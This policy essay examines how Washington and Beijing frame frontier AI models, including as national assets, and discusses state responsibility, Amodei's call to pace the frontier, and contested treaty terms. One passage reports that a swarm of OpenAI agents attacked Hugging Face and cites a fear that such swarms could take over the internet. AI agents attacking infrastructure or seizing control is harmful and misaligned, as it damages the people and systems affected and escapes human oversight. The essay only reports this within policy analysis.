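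The fourth meaning would require the most of both governments. It has a precedent in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which both the United States and China have joined. Under the treaty, a state is responsible for its national activities in space even when a private company carries them out, and it must authorise and supervise the company. In January 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada billed the Soviet Union about 6 million Canadian dollars for the clean-up, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million in 1981.

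### The argument for a shared vocabulary

The fourth meaning is the one that could help arms control. The argument has four premises:

1. A government that claims control over a model accepts responsibility for what happens to it.
2. If both governments make this claim, both take on the same duties of custody.
3. They can compare how well each performs those duties.
4. They can exchange promises to perform them.

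On this view, the United States and China would each only have to say that it is responsible for the models on its territory. They would not have to agree about who is ahead or whose political system is better.

Government controls on a model do not by themselves make the government responsible for how the model is used. International law does not usually hold a state responsible for what a private company does, unless the state directs or controls the company's conduct. A state must not knowingly let people use its territory to harm other countries, but that duty is much less demanding than the one in space law. The United States also licenses rifle exports without taking responsibility for every crime later committed with those rifles. Washington and Beijing would therefore have to accept responsibility for their models explicitly, as governments did for satellites, and neither has done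 so.

The two governments also probably would not take on the same duties. Companies with closed models would have to guard the weights, while companies that release weights would also have to answer for publishing them. That additional duty would fall mainly on Chinese companies.

Comparing and exchanging duties is more realistic. But negotiators could use RAND's security levels for this without calling anything an asset.

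### Objections to the label

Calling a model a national asset suggests that the country should build a better one and keep it from rivals, which is a poor way to open talks on restraint. Still, governments have sometimes agreed to give up things they valued. In 2000 the United States and Russia each promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium. Russian officials regarded theirs as valuable reactor fuel and wanted to burn it, while many Americans thought of theirs as dangerous waste. When Washington later decided that it would be cheaper to dilute its plutonium and bury it, Moscow objected that the Americans could recover it. President Vladimir Putin suspended the agreement in October 2016, mainly because relations had collapsed, though he also cited American failure to carry it out. The agreement shows that two governments can sign a deal on something that one considers an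 asset and the other a liability, but they may later disagree about what counts as disposing of it.

Relative gains are a more serious problem. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib argues that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. If he is right about China, a promise to respect each other's existing assets would be unattractive to Beijing because it would preserve the American lead. Duties of custody raise less of a problem, because a Chinese laboratory does not fall further behind by securing its models.

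The label may also encourage secrecy. After the US Congress put atomic energy under strict government control in 1946, American officials stopped sharing most nuclear information even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb. The two countries did not resume full cooperation until 1958. Officials who thought of model weights the same way would be reluctant to list data centres, share test results or admit a theft, and every agreement on custody or incidents would need at least one of these. They could separate the secrets from the procedures, for instance by publishing a security standard without saying where the weights are, but security agencies tend to classify both.

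Private ownership of the models is another difficulty. Chhabra (2025), an Anthropic executive, told a Senate committee that AI companies have a responsibility to put America's national security first. Three months later, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand that it drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A company can accept a public duty and still disagree with the government about what the duty requires. Space law suggests that a state can take responsibility for a private company, but only if it has the legal power to supervise the company, and the US government has very little such power over AI.

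### Amodei's essay and the charge of zero-sum thinking

On 12 September 2026, eight days before the New York talks, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the most discussed American argument about AI as a source of advantage. He wanted companies to slow the improvement of their models for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, largely because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what badly aligned models might do if they were more capable. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

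His plan has three steps, which he did not think had to come strictly in order:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuous access, similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and with attention to checking compliance.

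The passage on China attracted more attention than the plan did. Amodei sided with Bessent and saw a "grave danger" to America and everyone else if China moved ahead. He expected Chinese projects to run the risks that American companies were trying to prevent. Even if they avoided them, he thought China would be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Democracies could therefore slow down only by as much as they were ahead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes the passage and sets out the reasoning.

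On this reasoning, an American lead of eight months allows at most eight months of extra safety work. If Washington could hold China back enough to stretch the lead to 20 months, American companies would have another year to make their models safe. Amodei favoured such measures and thought they could widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years. But Beijing would see China falling another year behind, at a time when Amodei expects AI to matter most in world politics.

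The Chinese reaction was hostile. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) counted 12 mentions of China in the essay. The newspaper, which belongs to the Communist Party's press group, quoted the telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang calling the argument groundless and contradictory, because Amodei wanted both to restrict China and to cooperate with it. The two aims are not strictly contradictory, since the United States competed with the Soviet Union for decades while negotiating with it. But a government that wants cooperation usually has to say what the other side would gain, and China would not gain from a wider American lead.

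*Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser's letter in Singapore's Straits Times, argued that China could not be expected to negotiate after such labels. It cited a study in which hostile descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats. The study did not cover political leaders, who have often negotiated with governments they insulted. Bauschard agreed that the United States could not stop while China continued, but asked what a lead meant. A country might be ahead in cyberattacks and behind in robotics or factories, and a higher benchmark score does not mean it can build more drones. He also cited a 2025 warning that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan if they thought American companies were about to gain a lasting advantage.

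Chinese officials and analysts have objected to this way of thinking more generally. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that China sees the main problem in the competition as America's "zero sum" mindset, its hope of widening the gap. *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says* (Tian, 2026) reports that after the May summit, People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation.

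However, Chinese commentators also track which country is ahead. Asia Times (2026) reported that state media and commentators attributed the September talks to Washington's fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, has said that China needs its own Mythos.

Commercial motives complicate the American argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the story of a race serves the companies that promote it. Its first example is the head of Scale AI, a data company, who bought a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Trump's inauguration telling him that America had to win "the AI War". Global Times made the same accusation against Anthropic. These motives give Chinese negotiators a reason to discount the claim that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, but the claim could be true even if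 companies profit from it.

Both governments at first suspected that the call to slow down was meant to help their rival. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while the Chinese side called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States.

### The words the leaders adopted

Trump and Xi have not called their models assets in any of their published commitments on AI. The terms they did use are at least official, but each obscures some disagreement between the two sides.

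| Term | American use | Chinese use | Still unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super intelligence | The official name for AI | Beijing "respects" the choice but still writes AI (人工智能) | Whether it covers all AI |
| Human control | Military decisions, in Bessent's account | AI in general | Who decides, and when |
| Strategic stability | The relationship as a whole | The same (建设性战略稳定) | Whether it limits any weapon or model |
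| Incident | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" | What counts as one |

The White House announced that both leaders had adopted the term "super intelligence". A day later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that Beijing respected the American choice and that the parties could communicate further "to seek consensus", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). This implies that they had not reached consensus. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people. If a treaty limited "super intelligence" without defining it, one government could apply the term to every chatbot while the other applied it only to AI that does not exist yet.

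In nuclear arms control, "strategic stability" means specifically that neither side has much to gain from striking first or from rapidly building more weapons. The new Sino-American phrase is broader. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026) presents "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability" as a vision for relations in general, and a ShanghaiTech University strategy note treats it as a new phase of great-power rivalry. The older meaning would be more useful for AI because it would let officials discuss Bauschard's worry directly, by asking whether one country's lead could become so large that the other felt it had to act before it was too late.

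"Incident" can be translated into Chinese in two ways. The Chinese translation of Xiao (2026), *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes a growing number of incidents involving frontier systems as 事故, which normally means accidents. China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents use 事件, a broader word that also covers deliberate attacks. A theft of model weights is a 事件 but hardly a 事故, so the choice of word could decide whether Beijing thinks it has to send a warning.

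The Chinese word 安全 causes a similar problem, because it means both safety and security. An American who proposes talks on AI safety may be thinking of a model that escapes its developer's control. A Chinese official can take the same phrase to include foreign spying or political content.

Scholars have already done some work on defining terms. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and Brookings have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019, and each has published three reports on AI terms, according to a June 2026 CISS report. Officials could start from those reports, but they would still have to choose the definitions themselves because the scholars' definitions aren't binding.

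### Danger and ownership

The two governments have agreed more often when discussing danger than when discussing ownership. The 2024 nuclear statement and the incident channel both concern dangers that either country could face. During the September visit, Xi proposed that the two sides "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". Claims of ownership, by contrast, have mostly led to export controls, bans and the accusation of distillation.

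This evidence that talking about danger helps the two sides agree is weaker than it looks, because the subjects they discussed in those terms were also the easiest to agree on. They might have reached the same results with different wording. Talking about danger has also failed to produce agreement. Bessent's protocol against non-state actors was entirely about a common threat, but the September texts left it out.

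Officials can also use the word "dangerous" to accuse the other side. Bessent has called Chinese models dangerous, and China's minister of state security has said much the same of Mythos. The word helps the two sides agree only when officials say what a model did or can do, such as break into hospitals, and leave out the developer's nationality. Before the talks, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommended something similar, a way for the two governments to define urgent safety concerns. Xiao does not expect dialogue to end the competition, but she thinks the two countries are at least starting to agree that AI safety matters. She notes that the heads of DeepSeek and Z.ai have recently spoken in public about safety evaluation.

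### A laboratory that wants to publish its weights

Suppose a private Chinese laboratory has trained a model that is better than any open-weight model at breaking into hospital networks. It wants to publish the weights because it has too few chips to serve foreign customers itself. Officials in Beijing call the model a national asset, but that doesn't determine whether they should let the laboratory publish it.

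If the model is property, the laboratory owns it and may give it away. If it is a source of advantage, security officials would want to keep it from the Americans, while trade officials would want businesses all over the world to build on Chinese technology. The American AI Action Plan made the trade argument for American open models. If the model is dangerous and must be guarded, the decision to release it depends on what testers find. If the state is responsible for the model, Beijing could allow the release but should expect questions from Washington if criminals then used it to attack an American hospital.

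Officials could also restrict the wrong models. A rule for national assets would cover a model that designs excellent chips, which may be worth billions but be no use to a criminal. It could easily miss a small model that writes malicious code, which may do great harm even if it is worth almost nothing. The Chinese legal experts' proposal in May to keep the "most sensitive" frontier models from public release has the same ambiguity, since a model can be sensitive because it is valuable or because it is dangerous.

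The case is harder for Washington if the laboratory is American, because the courts might not let the government stop the publication. The US government would then have to explain to Beijing why it could not control a model it had called a national asset. Chinese officials might not believe the explanation, and might blame Washington for a publication it could not prevent.

Negotiators can avoid these problems by leaving out the word "asset". A joint text could name an ability that worries both sides, such as breaking into a hospital network, and require that models be tested for it before they are published. The two governments would not need to agree on what a model is worth or who it belongs to.
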